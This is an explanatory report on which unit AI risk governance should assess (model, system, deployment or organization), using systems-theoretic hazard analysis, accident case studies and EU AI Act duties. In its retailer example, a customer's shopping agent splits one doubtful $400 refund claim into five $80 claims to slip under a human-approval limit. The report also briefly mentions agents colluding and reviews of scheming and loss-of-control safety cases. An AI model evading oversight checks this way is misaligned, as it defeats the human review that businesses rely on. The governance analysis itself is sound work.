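# Organizations, Deployments or Model Lineages: Choosing the Unit of AI Risk Governance

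## What a unit of analysis is and which units compete

AI risk governance consists of the laws, standards, audits and company policies that people use to try to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. The unit of analysis is the thing whose risk someone assesses. A transport inspector, for example, will find different dangers when examining one taxi, a make of car, a taxi firm or the traffic of a whole city. Specialists in AI governance disagree about which unit to choose.

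In one example, a furniture retailer runs a customer-service agent on its website that answers questions about deliveries, looks up orders and issues small refunds. The retailer bought the agent from a software vendor, which built it on a large language model, a neural network that produces text. An AI developer sells access to that model. An assessor can draw at least six boundaries around this product.

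| Unit | Definition | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A trained neural network, that is, its architecture and learned parameters | The language model on the developer's servers |
| Model lineage | A set of models linked by descent through fine-tuning, merging, distillation or training on one another's outputs | The developer's base model, the chat version it sells, and a smaller model that imitates the chat version |
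| System | A model together with its tools, filters, prompts, access rules and computing budget | The vendor's agent, with its order search, refund tool and content filter |
| Deployment | A system that a particular operator puts to use, for particular users and purposes | The agent on this retailer's site, serving this retailer's customers |
| Organization | A company or other body that develops, sells or operates AI, with its staff, security, incentives and ways of deciding | The developer, the vendor or the retailer |
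| Ecosystem | Systems of several owners that interact, with the infrastructure they share | The agent, customers' own shopping agents, the bank's fraud detector and the cloud service beneath them |

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, merging combines the parameters of several models, and distillation trains one model to imitate another. Some documentation already tracks these lines of descent. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a public summary of the model's design, tests and limits, states that the model is not a modification of an earlier one. The company's card for a later model, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, refers readers to the preceding version's card for acceptable uses.

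System and deployment are easy to confuse. The vendor could sell the same agent to a pharmacy, where a wrong answer about a dose might injure someone. That would be a far more dangerous deployment of an identical system. A system used by a developer's own staff inside the company is an internal deployment, whether or not the company ever releases it.

### Four jobs for one word

In debates about the right unit, "unit" can mean what an assessor examines, what makes a rule apply (the regulatory trigger), who must comply (the duty-holder), or where a control acts. The regulatory trigger is a measurable property such as training compute or annual revenue. The duty-holder is a person or organization, and is also responsible for any breach.

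With older software, the answers were often the same. A bank that built its own credit-scoring program chose the data, trained the model, ran it and was responsible for it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts such tightly integrated production with general-purpose AI, where specialized firms each do part of the work and control is spread among them. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), no organization now holds the whole chain from model and computing power to application and deployment.

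Under European law, the four can all differ. The EU AI Act distinguishes three roles, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists as the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system and the deployer. Here they are the developer, the vendor and the retailer. If the developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) to train its model, the Act by default treats the model as a systemic risk. The trigger is the amount of computation, the duty-holder is the developer, and it must assess the model. But the code of practice that accompanies the Act includes input and output filters and staged access among the suitable safeguards, and those act on the system.

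The same agent also falls under the Act's transparency duties for chatbots, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates from 2 August 2026. These duties apply because the agent talks to people, regardless of the size of the training run, and the vendor has to build the notice into the interface. The retailer may add its own rule that an employee must approve any refund above $100. A single transaction triggers that rule, and the refund tool enforces it.

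Separating these jobs narrows some disputes, such as the one over training compute. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) consider four kinds of trigger: properties of the developer, costs of development, properties of the model, and impact in use. They find compute a weak predictor of risk because it leaves out how people distribute and adopt a model. Yet a developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas test results arrive only after development and figures on impact only after release. They would therefore use compute, if at all, as an easy first filter. Compute can serve as a trigger even if it measures danger badly, because the real assessment comes afterwards. It would fail as a trigger if dangerous models regularly fell below the threshold, which becomes more likely as computing effort shifts from training to use.

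Bommasani and colleagues also warn against triggers based on a company's general size, since firms with few employees, such as DeepSeek in China, can build influential models. This is an objection to using the organization as a trigger, but not to the separate proposal that auditors should examine whole companies.

The dispute over whether the developer or the deployer should have final authority can similarly be partly resolved by separating the decisions each makes. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) grants that the developer knows the model best but holds that it may still be badly placed to judge a particular action inside a particular business. For example, the developer can test the model for dangerous abilities while a retailer using the model decides which refunds to allow. They conflict only when the developer forbids something the retailer wants to do, and then one of them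 must have the final say.

The four jobs still can't be assigned arbitrarily. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) assumes that those who control a process can answer for it, and argues that software that decides and acts without human intervention can break this link between control and responsibility. If a law made the retailer answer for flaws in the model's parameters, which only the developer can change, the retailer could pay fines or switch the agent off, but it could not fix the flaws.

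### Where the model ends and the system begins

The EU AI Act gives model providers and system providers different duties, so a provider's duties depend on where the line between model and system is drawn. According to the Act's recitals, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission reasons that both sets of rules apply to agents, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also has an interface. The Act does not clearly define "model" itself.

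Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, call this the boundary problem. They screened 896 academic papers, read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms and 43 of models. Most official definitions come from the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. Between 2019 and 2024, its notion of a model broadened from a representation of the outside world to also cover almost any component that turns inputs into outputs.

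Their own definition limits a model to its trained parameters and its architecture, which is the exact specification of how those parameters turn an input into an output. A system contains one or more models, an interface to an environment, and the configuration that connects the parts. In the retailer's agent, the model includes the weights and any adapter the vendor has trained, which is a small set of extra parameters that adjusts the model and cannot work alone. The vendor's standing instructions to the model, the setting that controls how random its answers are, and the database of delivery policies it searches belong to the system.

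Filters are hard to classify as part of a model or part of the system around it. A list of banned words is not part of a model, but many filters are themselves trained networks. Sun and colleagues say in one place that a trained filter may count as part of a model, and in another they class output filters as system components. Another of their rules suggests a clearer answer. Under it, trained parts form one model when they jointly produce a single inference and cannot do so separately. A filter that works on its own would then be a second model inside the same system.

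Developers do not keep to this distinction in their publications. OpenAI issued a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Sun and colleagues cite the Gemini 3 Pro card, in which Google DeepMind includes "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering" among the model's protections. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), however, describes safety filters as "out-of-model mitigations". Conversely, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes itself as a model card. The label matters to a buyer because, if a developer runs its safety tests with a filter switched on and the vendor buys access without that filter, the published results do not describe what the vendor bought.

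Expert reviewers have run into the same difficulty. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people spent about four person-months reviewing the one Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not tell whether the "AI model" in the argument meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to some of the laboratory's staff or to all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. Without knowing both, they could not judge whether the evidence was strong enough for the danger.

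Sun and colleagues expect such ambiguity to cause three kinds of regulatory failure: misallocated obligations, duplicated compliance work and gaps in enforcement. In the retailer's case, a regulator might hold the vendor to duties that only the developer can perform. The developer and vendor might both pay to test the same filter, or each might assume that the other had tested it.

The court and regulatory cases that Sun and colleagues offer are less conclusive than their argument. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. The defendants blamed the third-party language model inside the app, but the court looked at how they had changed the system prompts, configured the safety limits and designed the interaction. It reached the verdict without any new definition, and Sun and colleagues agree with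 the result.

Italy's action against ChatGPT is more troubling. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority restricted the service, partly over the personal data that OpenAI had used for training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures and user controls, but the company did not publicly clarify whether the data still influenced the model. The control acted on the system, but part of the problem was in the model. OpenAI owned both, so the regulator was at least dealing with the right company. It might not have been in the retailer's case, which involved three companies.

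A sharper definition would not have removed personal data from the parameters, and Sun and colleagues do not claim it would. They also leave open how much a model must change to count as a new one. They recommend keeping the technical term narrow, extending a law's scope through explicit provisions when it needs to reach further, and letting companies divide the work by contract as long as someone identifiable bears each duty.

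### How attention widened

Over a few years, the focus of AI policy has widened beyond models. In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a first shift from models to systems, as developers added filters, tools and access controls to their models, and as performance came to depend on how much computing power a model could use while answering. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, add that outsiders can now cheaply raise a model's abilities after release, in ways its developer cannot fully foresee when testing it. A second shift, toward organizations, is under way, and its advocates include Brundage and the policy analysts Ball and Ramakrishnan. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on earlier technological disasters to argue that safety depends on people,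 incentives and institutions as well as on reliable components. The older units remain in use. Goemans and colleagues want governance of models to continue alongside the rest, and most of the duties the EU places on developers still attach to models.

### Hazards that no single part contains

A wider unit of analysis is worth the extra work only if it reveals something that a narrower one misses. For example, an office building might have electric door locks that stay shut when the power fails, to keep burglars out, and a fire system that cuts the power when it detects smoke. If one engineer tests the locks and another tests the fire system, both will find that their device works as designed, even though the two together would trap everyone inside during a fire.

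An emergent hazard is a dangerous state that arises from interactions between parts and that nobody can find by examining the parts separately. In this example, the hazard is a burning building with locked exits. An interaction failure occurs when parts that each behave acceptably cause harm together, as when someone trapped behind those exits dies. Neither term would apply if a worn spring had jammed the lock, because a test of the lock would have found the fault.

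A locksmith who asks what happens in a fire has begun to examine the building as well as the lock. Whether a hazard counts as emergent depends on where the assessor drew the boundary. Safety engineers look across that boundary using methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which derives hazards from flaws in a control structure.

The furniture retailer could have the same kind of problem. Its agent grants refunds that fit the written policy, and its refund tool pays up to $100 without an employee's approval. A customer's shopping agent, instructed to recover as much money as possible, splits one doubtful $400 claim into five $80 claims, and all five are paid. The model followed the policy, the tool enforced its limit and the shopping agent followed its instructions, but the retailer lost the human check it relied on for large refunds. Goemans and colleagues argue more generally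 that an evaluator who studies one model in isolation cannot assess failures in which agents miscoordinate, conflict or collude.

Some ecosystem-scale dangers are not emergent in this sense. Goemans and colleagues also describe monoculture, in which one or a few models become so dominant that a subtle flaw appears everywhere. The damage may be enormous, but the flaw is in a single part, so the developer could in principle find it by testing that model more thoroughly. In the retailer's case, by contrast, more thorough testing of the language model would never reveal the five refund claims.

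## How systems-theoretic analysis finds hazards that no single part causes

Engineers encountered hazards like the retailer's long before AI agents existed. At a chemical plant in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of water that cooled it. Its programmers had instructions to make it sound an alarm and leave every control unchanged if any fault occurred in the plant. One day, the plant had just added catalyst and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

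### Safety as a control problem

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson uses this accident to show that better components would not have helped. The sensor, the valves and the software all worked as designed, but the plant had no rule for how they should work together to keep cooling water flowing whenever catalyst did. To follow such a rule, the programmers would have had the software open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

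Leveson calls such a rule a constraint. Her 2004 accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), explains accidents as failures to enforce constraints. A broken part, such as a stuck valve, can violate a constraint, but so can a bad instruction or a manager's decision to postpone maintenance.

The model separates safety from reliability. An engineer can test a valve to establish its reliability, the probability that it will meet its specification over time, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. *Unsafe at any AUC* makes the same distinction for AI. Responsible developers need high scores for accuracy, fairness and robustness, but these scores describe a component and cannot establish that the whole system is safe.

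A controller such as a home thermostat needs a goal (20 degrees), a way to act (the boiler), feedback (a thermometer) and a process model, which is its stored information about the state of the thing it controls. A thermostat above a radiator may register 20 degrees and turn the heating off while the rest of the room is at 15. The thermometer is accurate and the boiler works, but the process model does not match the actual temperature of the room. Leveson considers such mismatches the most frequent source of accidents that arise from interactions. In one case, software raised an aircraft's landing gear because it had no record that the plane was on the ground. People also have process models, which engineers usually call mental models.

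The same loop recurs at higher levels. A shift manager controls operators through procedures and learns from their reports. A company controls its managers through budgets and audits, and a regulator controls the company through standards and inspections. Together these loops form the control structure. Leveson draws one hierarchy for developing a product and another for operating it, because a manufacturer may control only the first. The manufacturer must tell its customers what conditions of use it assumed, and they must report what happens in practice.

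### Where older methods fall short

To build a fault tree, analysts start from an accident and work backward to the combinations of faults that could produce it. In failure modes and effects analysis, they start from each part's possible failures and work forward to the consequences. They can then estimate how often faults will coincide. Suppose an aircraft battery malfunctions and gives off smoke on one flight in 1,000, and the system for clearing smoke breaks down on one flight in 1,000. If the two faults are independent, analysts can multiply their probabilities to find that both occur on one flight in a million.

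The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a real incident in which a battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the smoke-clearing system. In a design like that, the first fault causes the second, so the true probability of both in the example would be one in 1,000. An analyst who knows about the dependence can add it to a fault tree, so the difficulty is discovering it.

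These methods handle software poorly because it does not wear out or break at random. The program in the English reactor ran exactly as written. Leveson criticizes fault trees that contain a box labeled "Software Fails", which does not identify anything an engineer could fix.

Tracing a chain of events backward also leaves the choice of cause to the investigator. In 1995 an American Airlines pilot approaching Cali, Colombia, typed "R" into the flight computer instead of "ROZO", and the aircraft turned toward mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations for the keystroke, including a hurried crew, a chart that did not match the computer's database, poor training and the lack of an international standard for such databases. Each explanation fits the facts and implicates a different party.

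One comparison suggests the control view finds more in practice. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes two expert teams that analyzed the same part of a fertilizer plant. One used HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which engineers look for deviations such as "no flow" in a pipe. The other used STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. Neither team knew of a hydrogen fire that occurred once the plant was running. The HAZOP team produced 436 recommended actions but missed a valve requirement that contributed to the fire. The STPA team anticipated the fire's causes with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

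The study covers only one plant, and one of its authors, John Thomas, also co-wrote the STPA handbook. The handbook states that in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found and more. But Leveson's 2026 paper says that few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist, and that many of the published ones have weaknesses, such as simple test cases and inexperienced STPA teams.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

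The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX help show what the control view adds, because they involved both a faulty sensor and a series of bad interactions. A Lion Air aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*.

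Each aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. A program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when that angle became too large, relied on only one of them. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that in both crashes that sensor failed and MCAS responded to a false reading. Older methods should have caught this part of the problem. The committee notes that relying on a single sensor went against long-standing engineering principles and a requirement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

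The next factor in the accidents was the pilots' mistaken mental model of the aircraft. On every earlier Boeing aircraft, a pilot could stop an unwanted movement of the stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail, just by moving the control column. MCAS overrode that protection, according to Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), which draws on a review by several aviation authorities. The pilots could not correct their mental model because Boeing had concealed MCAS from them, according to House investigators cited in Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

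Boeing's engineers had a mistaken model of the pilots. The committee's report criticized their assumptions about how quickly crews would respond, according to Business Jet Traveler. Management had reasons not to examine those assumptions closely, since it was under pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo and keep to its schedule, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports.

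At the top of the chain, the FAA depended on Boeing for much of its feedback. *Unsafe at any AUC* recounts that Boeing cited the subsystem's successful use in the KC-46 military tanker as sufficient evidence of safety. The MAX version differed in important ways. Boeing had assumed that a component safe in one aircraft would be safe in another, which is the mistake Leveson warns of with the valve.

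The assessment standards also had a weakness. Rose (2024), in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, examines guidance on combining a failure with an operational event, such as flight outside the normal range. Engineers following this guidance are supposed to make sure that the two are independent. Rose questions whether they are independent in the case of MCAS, with good reason, because an unwanted nose-down push can itself take an aircraft outside its normal range.

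The committee blamed the engineers, the management and the FAA together. Its Republican members called the report partisan, but a dispute over how to divide the blame would not change the technical chain. A more serious reservation is that this chain is easy to see in hindsight. STAMP organizes the facts well, but that does not prove an analyst using it in 2016 would have found them.

### STPA, step by step

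STPA is meant for use before an accident, ideally before anyone has built the system. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps, which the furniture retailer can follow.

Suppose the retailer buys a second agent, from another vendor, to screen refund claims for fraud. The refund agent's specification requires it to decide on each claim within one minute and to pay any claim that fits the written policy and is not on a hold list. The fraud agent's specification allows it five minutes to examine each claim and put suspicious ones on the hold list for an employee to review. Each vendor tests its own agent, and both pass every test.

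A loss is anything the stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a leak of private data or damage to a reputation. A hazard is a system state that the designers can influence and that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. For a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, while wind blowing toward a city is an outside condition.

The retailer wants to avoid losing money to fraud and making honest customers wait for their money. The two hazards are therefore that the retailer pays a claim before it has been screened, and that a genuine claim is still unpaid after the promised 14 days. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, so the retailer must pay no claim before screening ends and must pay every genuine claim within 14 days.

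The analyst now draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, with command arrows pointing down and feedback arrows pointing up. At the top, an operations manager sets both agents' time limits and receives a weekly report. The fraud agent can place a hold, which restricts the refund agent. The refund agent can order a payment, which the payment system carries out.

The drawing already shows that the refund agent gets no signal when a check finishes, because the hold list contains only suspicious claims. The agent therefore cannot tell a claim that has passed screening from one that has not been screened.

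**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst looks for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four types.

| Type | Refund agent's command to pay | Fraud agent's command to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command | Leaves a genuine claim unpaid | Lets a fraudulent claim through |
| Giving the command | Pays a claim that is on hold | Holds a genuine claim |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | Pays before the fraud check has finished | Places the hold after the payment |
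| Stopping it too soon or continuing it too long | Does not apply, because a payment is a single act | Lifts the hold before an employee has reviewed the claim |

Leveson and Thomas describe these four categories as provably complete. That claim applies only to the categories themselves, so an analyst can still overlook a circumstance in which a command would be dangerous.

Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe command might occur or why a safe one might fail to take effect. In one scenario, a fraudulent $90 claim arrives at noon. At 12:01 the refund agent finds no hold and pays. At 12:04 the fraud agent correctly places a hold, but the money has already gone. Both agents meet their specifications, but the refund agent's process model is wrong because the feedback it needs does not exist.

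If fraudsters file 200 such claims over a weekend, the retailer loses $18,000. If the manager's weekly report counts correct holds, it will show 200 successes, and the manager will have no reason to intervene. In another scenario, the hold arrives in time, but the payment system has already queued the payment and cannot cancel it.

An obvious fix is to let the refund agent pay only after the fraud agent has cleared a claim. This can cause the other hazard in a new way, because if the fraud agent goes offline, every genuine claim will be delayed. The retailer therefore needs another rule, such as sending any claim not cleared within one day to an employee. Fixes often have such side effects, so analysts repeat the steps after changing a design.

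Running the two agents together for an afternoon might also have exposed the problem, but STPA can find it from the specifications, before the retailer has signed a contract. Either way, someone has to see both specifications, and neither vendor can do so unless the retailer or the other vendor shares the one it lacks.

### What analysts have found in AI development

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested whether STPA works for AI by applying it to three quite different systems. The first is a linear regression model developed in the Netherlands that predicts which premature infants will develop sepsis, with a clinician making the final decision. The second is a reinforcement learning system, which improves through trial and error. It is being developed in Canada to set insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human in the loop. The third case covered image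 generators that artists use to make storyboards.

The analysis relied on access to the people involved. For the insulin system, the lead author met with two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, the team held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

Rismani and colleagues found that STPA's main concepts and steps carry over to AI, with adjustments. People agree that a plane crash is a loss but disagree about many harms from AI, so the researchers define a loss as a violation of something a stakeholder values. Opaque models and complex outputs also make unsafe behavior harder to specify, much more so for an image generator than for a linear regression. The researchers turned these adjustments into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

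According to Rismani and colleagues, STPA helped them find hazards that build up from several small problems, account for social causes of harm, link each harm to someone who could reduce it, and plan for continued monitoring. Linking harms to people is especially useful for governance, because a benchmark score does not show whose decision needs to change. The study shows that the method is usable, but it was not designed to measure whether teams that use it later cause less harm.

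In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modeled a whole company, a generic frontier developer (one that builds the most capable AI models) whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They reconstructed its controls from public material, including companies' safety frameworks, and applied STPA and two other methods. FRAM examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to danger. STECA looks for missing responsibilities in an early description of a system, and it produced the findings on governance.

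The STECA model of the developer's control structure had 21 rows, and the analysis found about 50 points on which the published descriptions were incomplete or inconsistent. Four control actions had no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on who has access to what
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarizing them each quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting AI use
- reporting incidents

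The documents also named someone with authority to expand a deployment by allowing temporary use before an audit, but no one with authority to scale one back.

Carlucci and colleagues stress that these are gaps in the public record. A real company may well have someone who can stop a deployment but not disclose it. This explanation is weaker for catastrophic risk assessments and quarterly summaries, because they correspond to legal duties in California, so outsiders should be able to verify them. In either case, testing a model would not show whether anyone is responsible for switching it off.

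### From emergence to organizations

This analysis may seem to support applying rules to companies, because safety emerges from interactions, and the people and incentives that shape those interactions are in companies.

The fact that some hazards arise only from interactions between parts is not enough to make the company the right unit of risk governance. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that risk governance must happen at the level of the system, but its definition of an AI system includes political and economic forces as well as procurement, workplace culture and software. The same argument would therefore extend the unit beyond the company to the market and the state.

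The analyst draws the system boundary before STPA begins, so the method cannot determine where that boundary should be. Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and advise including the parts over which its designers have some control. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a construction company repairing a roof. The company can put up fences on that roof but not on the neighbor's, so its analysis covers only the roof it is repairing. If they followed this advice correctly, the developer of a language model, the retailer that uses it and a national regulator would each draw a different boundary around the same refund agent.

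Carlucci and colleagues set the boundary of their study at the edge of the developer's organization, so the gaps they found were in that organization. If they had drawn it around a hospital that uses the developer's model, they would have looked for gaps in the hospital. They acknowledge that the choice of boundary also affects which losses count. For the developer, the theft of a model is a loss of intellectual property, while for society it may mean the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous technology.

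A hazard that arises from interactions may still be fixable by changing one part of the system. A few lines of software could have prevented the accident at the English reactor. The retailer could enforce its new rule in the refund agent or in the payment system, or the manager could give the refund agent more time. STAMP also does not determine who should pay for the loss. Leveson expects the model to be of little use in lawsuits because it does not identify a particular person or group to blame.

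A better argument for looking at organizations depends on shared causes. Leveson (2026) distinguishes the events of an accident from the conditions that directly produced them, such as a bad valve design, and from systemic causes, such as production pressure or poor handling of changes. She expects removing systemic causes to improve safety most, because they affect many products at once. If an AI developer discourages its staff from reporting bad news, for example, this will probably affect every model it releases, and a regulator who examined one model at a time would keep finding the resulting problems without addressing their cause.

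The evidence for this argument comes largely from investigations of disasters, such as the explosion at the Texas City refinery, where staff had learned not to report safety problems upward. Investigators rarely visit plants that had an equally bad culture but never exploded, so nobody knows how strongly such a culture predicts an accident. *Unsafe at any AUC* says that rushed work, weak internal controls and a dislike of bad news are widespread in information technology. If so, these problems may be worth correcting everywhere, but a regulator cannot use them to decide which company to inspect first.

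STPA can still show that a boundary is too narrow. An analyst working for the refund agent's vendor would find that the safety of each payment depends on a list that another company's software writes. The vendor would then have to widen the analysis or tell the retailer in writing what it had assumed about the list.

### Judgment, probability and false assurance

Carlucci and colleagues say of their own work that two competent analysts can start from the same documents and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which open judgments to inspection but don't remove them. Specialists have tried to reduce the variation. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, observed that STPA had no formal structure and that people applied it ad hoc. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building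 Scenarios*, was still developing a formal way to write loss scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. If a law required AI companies to submit such analyses, a short list of hazards might mean that the company is safe or that the analyst missed some.

The method also produces no probabilities. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, and STPA assumes the worst case. An analyst cannot drop an unsafe action from the list just because a safeguard exists. This avoids the kind of false precision seen in the aircraft battery case. The manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

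A company with 50 gaps and the budget to close ten has to choose which ones to fix. Stakeholders can rank the losses by severity, but that ranking does not show how likely each loss is. Carlucci and colleagues do not rank their findings, because that would require incident and workload records that only the developers have. A regulator who wants to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk would need another method alongside STPA.

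Finally, people may mistake a completed analysis for safety. In 2006 a British Royal Air Force Nimrod crashed in Kandahar, Afghanistan. The official review concluded that safety work on the aircraft had concentrated on showing that it was safe rather than searching for features that might be unsafe. Leveson uses the case to criticize safety checks that come late in a project, but a company could also treat an STPA report as proof of safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* says this already happens in AI, where companies conduct audits and write documentation without evidence that these make anyone safer.

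Even a sincere analysis goes out of date. Scientists had shown that the catalyst in a Shell reactor at Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, would not react with a chemical that operators used to warm it up. The catalyst's composition later changed, nobody repeated the tests, and in 2014 the reactor exploded. Leveson recommends writing down the assumptions behind an analysis and checking whether they still hold. The retailer's analysis, for example, assumes that its staff can review every claim on hold within 14 days. If the fraud agent's vendor installs a new model that holds four times as many claims, that assumption could suddenly fail, even though neither agent's specification has changed.

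## Governing each deployment

The retailer would notice a backlog of held claims before either vendor did, because it knows how many claims arrive, how many employees can review them and which customers complain. Use-based regulation relies on this kind of knowledge. It attaches rules to what people do with AI rather than to how engineers built it, so its natural unit of analysis is the deployment.

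The argument begins with the claim that harm depends on context. Safety engineers have long worked on this basis, assessing a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this "downstream" safety. Their "upstream" safety concerns dangers that do not depend on a specific application, such as a model's ability to explain how to make bombs. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) note that a Ford F-150 pickup is far heavier and more powerful than a small Fiat, but an experienced driver in an F-150 at 10 miles per hour poses less risk than a teenager in a Fiat at 90.

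The same model can therefore be safe in one use and dangerous in another. If a pharmacy buys the retailer's agent, which answers one question in 1,000 wrongly, and each business's customers ask 10,000 questions a day, each business will give about ten wrong answers a day. A wrong answer may leave a retail customer waiting at home for a sofa on the wrong day, while a pharmacy customer may take the wrong dose. The error rate can also change with the use. Frazier and Reddie give the example of a model trained mainly on medical literature from North American hospitals, which may perform worse on records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa.

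Another premise is that operators know their own context. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that the companies using an AI system best understand how they will use it, and therefore what could go wrong if it fails.

Finally, technical definitions become outdated. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* gives the example of European rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers switched to using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and the resulting crops may be just as risky or riskier. A compute threshold encourages similar evasion, whereas a ban on discriminatory hiring applies whatever technique an employer uses.

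These premises support different conclusions. The importance of context is a reason to assess deployments, and the operator's knowledge is a reason to give the operator duties. Technical definitions become outdated, but that is only a reason not to use them as regulatory triggers. None of these premises implies that developers should have no duties. Governments license drivers and also set safety standards that manufacturers must meet before selling a car.

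### "AI safety is not a model property"

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a well-known version of the context argument, *AI safety is not a model property*, in their newsletter. Their main example is phishing, where an email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The wording is ordinary, and the malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer could therefore prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

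They limited this claim mainly to misuse and thought it applied less strongly to accidents. They also made exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They still thought testing models was useful, chiefly for early warning of what attackers could do.

The essay offers less support for deployment-based rules than its title suggests. In the phishing example, the operator is a criminal who intends harm, and a duty to assess risks will not restrain him. The email scanner belongs to someone else, who may have no dealings with the AI developer. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend searching an account's past requests for signs of abuse, which is a job for the company that hosts the model.

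In May of that year, Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, agree that safety often depends on the systems and processes around a model. But they want rules to apply to large developers, because those companies will probably build and control the most widely used systems. One can therefore accept that safety often depends on context and still reject the deployment as the main unit of governance.

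The argument also applies less well to agents. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about people who hide their purpose from a model. An agent that chooses its own steps can cause harm even when its operator is honest about the purpose, and in those cases the tendencies it acquired in training matter more.

### Europe's rules for high-risk uses

The EU AI Act is an example of deployment-based rules, because its "high-risk" category depends largely on what a system is for. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. Refunds are not on the Act's list, but if the retailer used the same language model, unchanged, to rank job applicants, that system would generally be high-risk.

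The retailer would then have duties as a deployer. The law firm Taylor Wessing quotes the Act's definition, which covers any person or body using an AI system "under its authority" except for personal, non-professional purposes. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, the retailer would have to:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
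- ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- tell applicants, and any affected workers, that it is using the system
- monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months

If the retailer had reason to think the system might present a risk even when used as instructed, the retailer would have to suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. This reporting is a feedback channel in a control structure, from the system's operators to its developers. The provider also has duties, including an assessment before the system goes into use.

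None of these deployer duties applies yet, so there is no enforcement record to show whether they reduce harm. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

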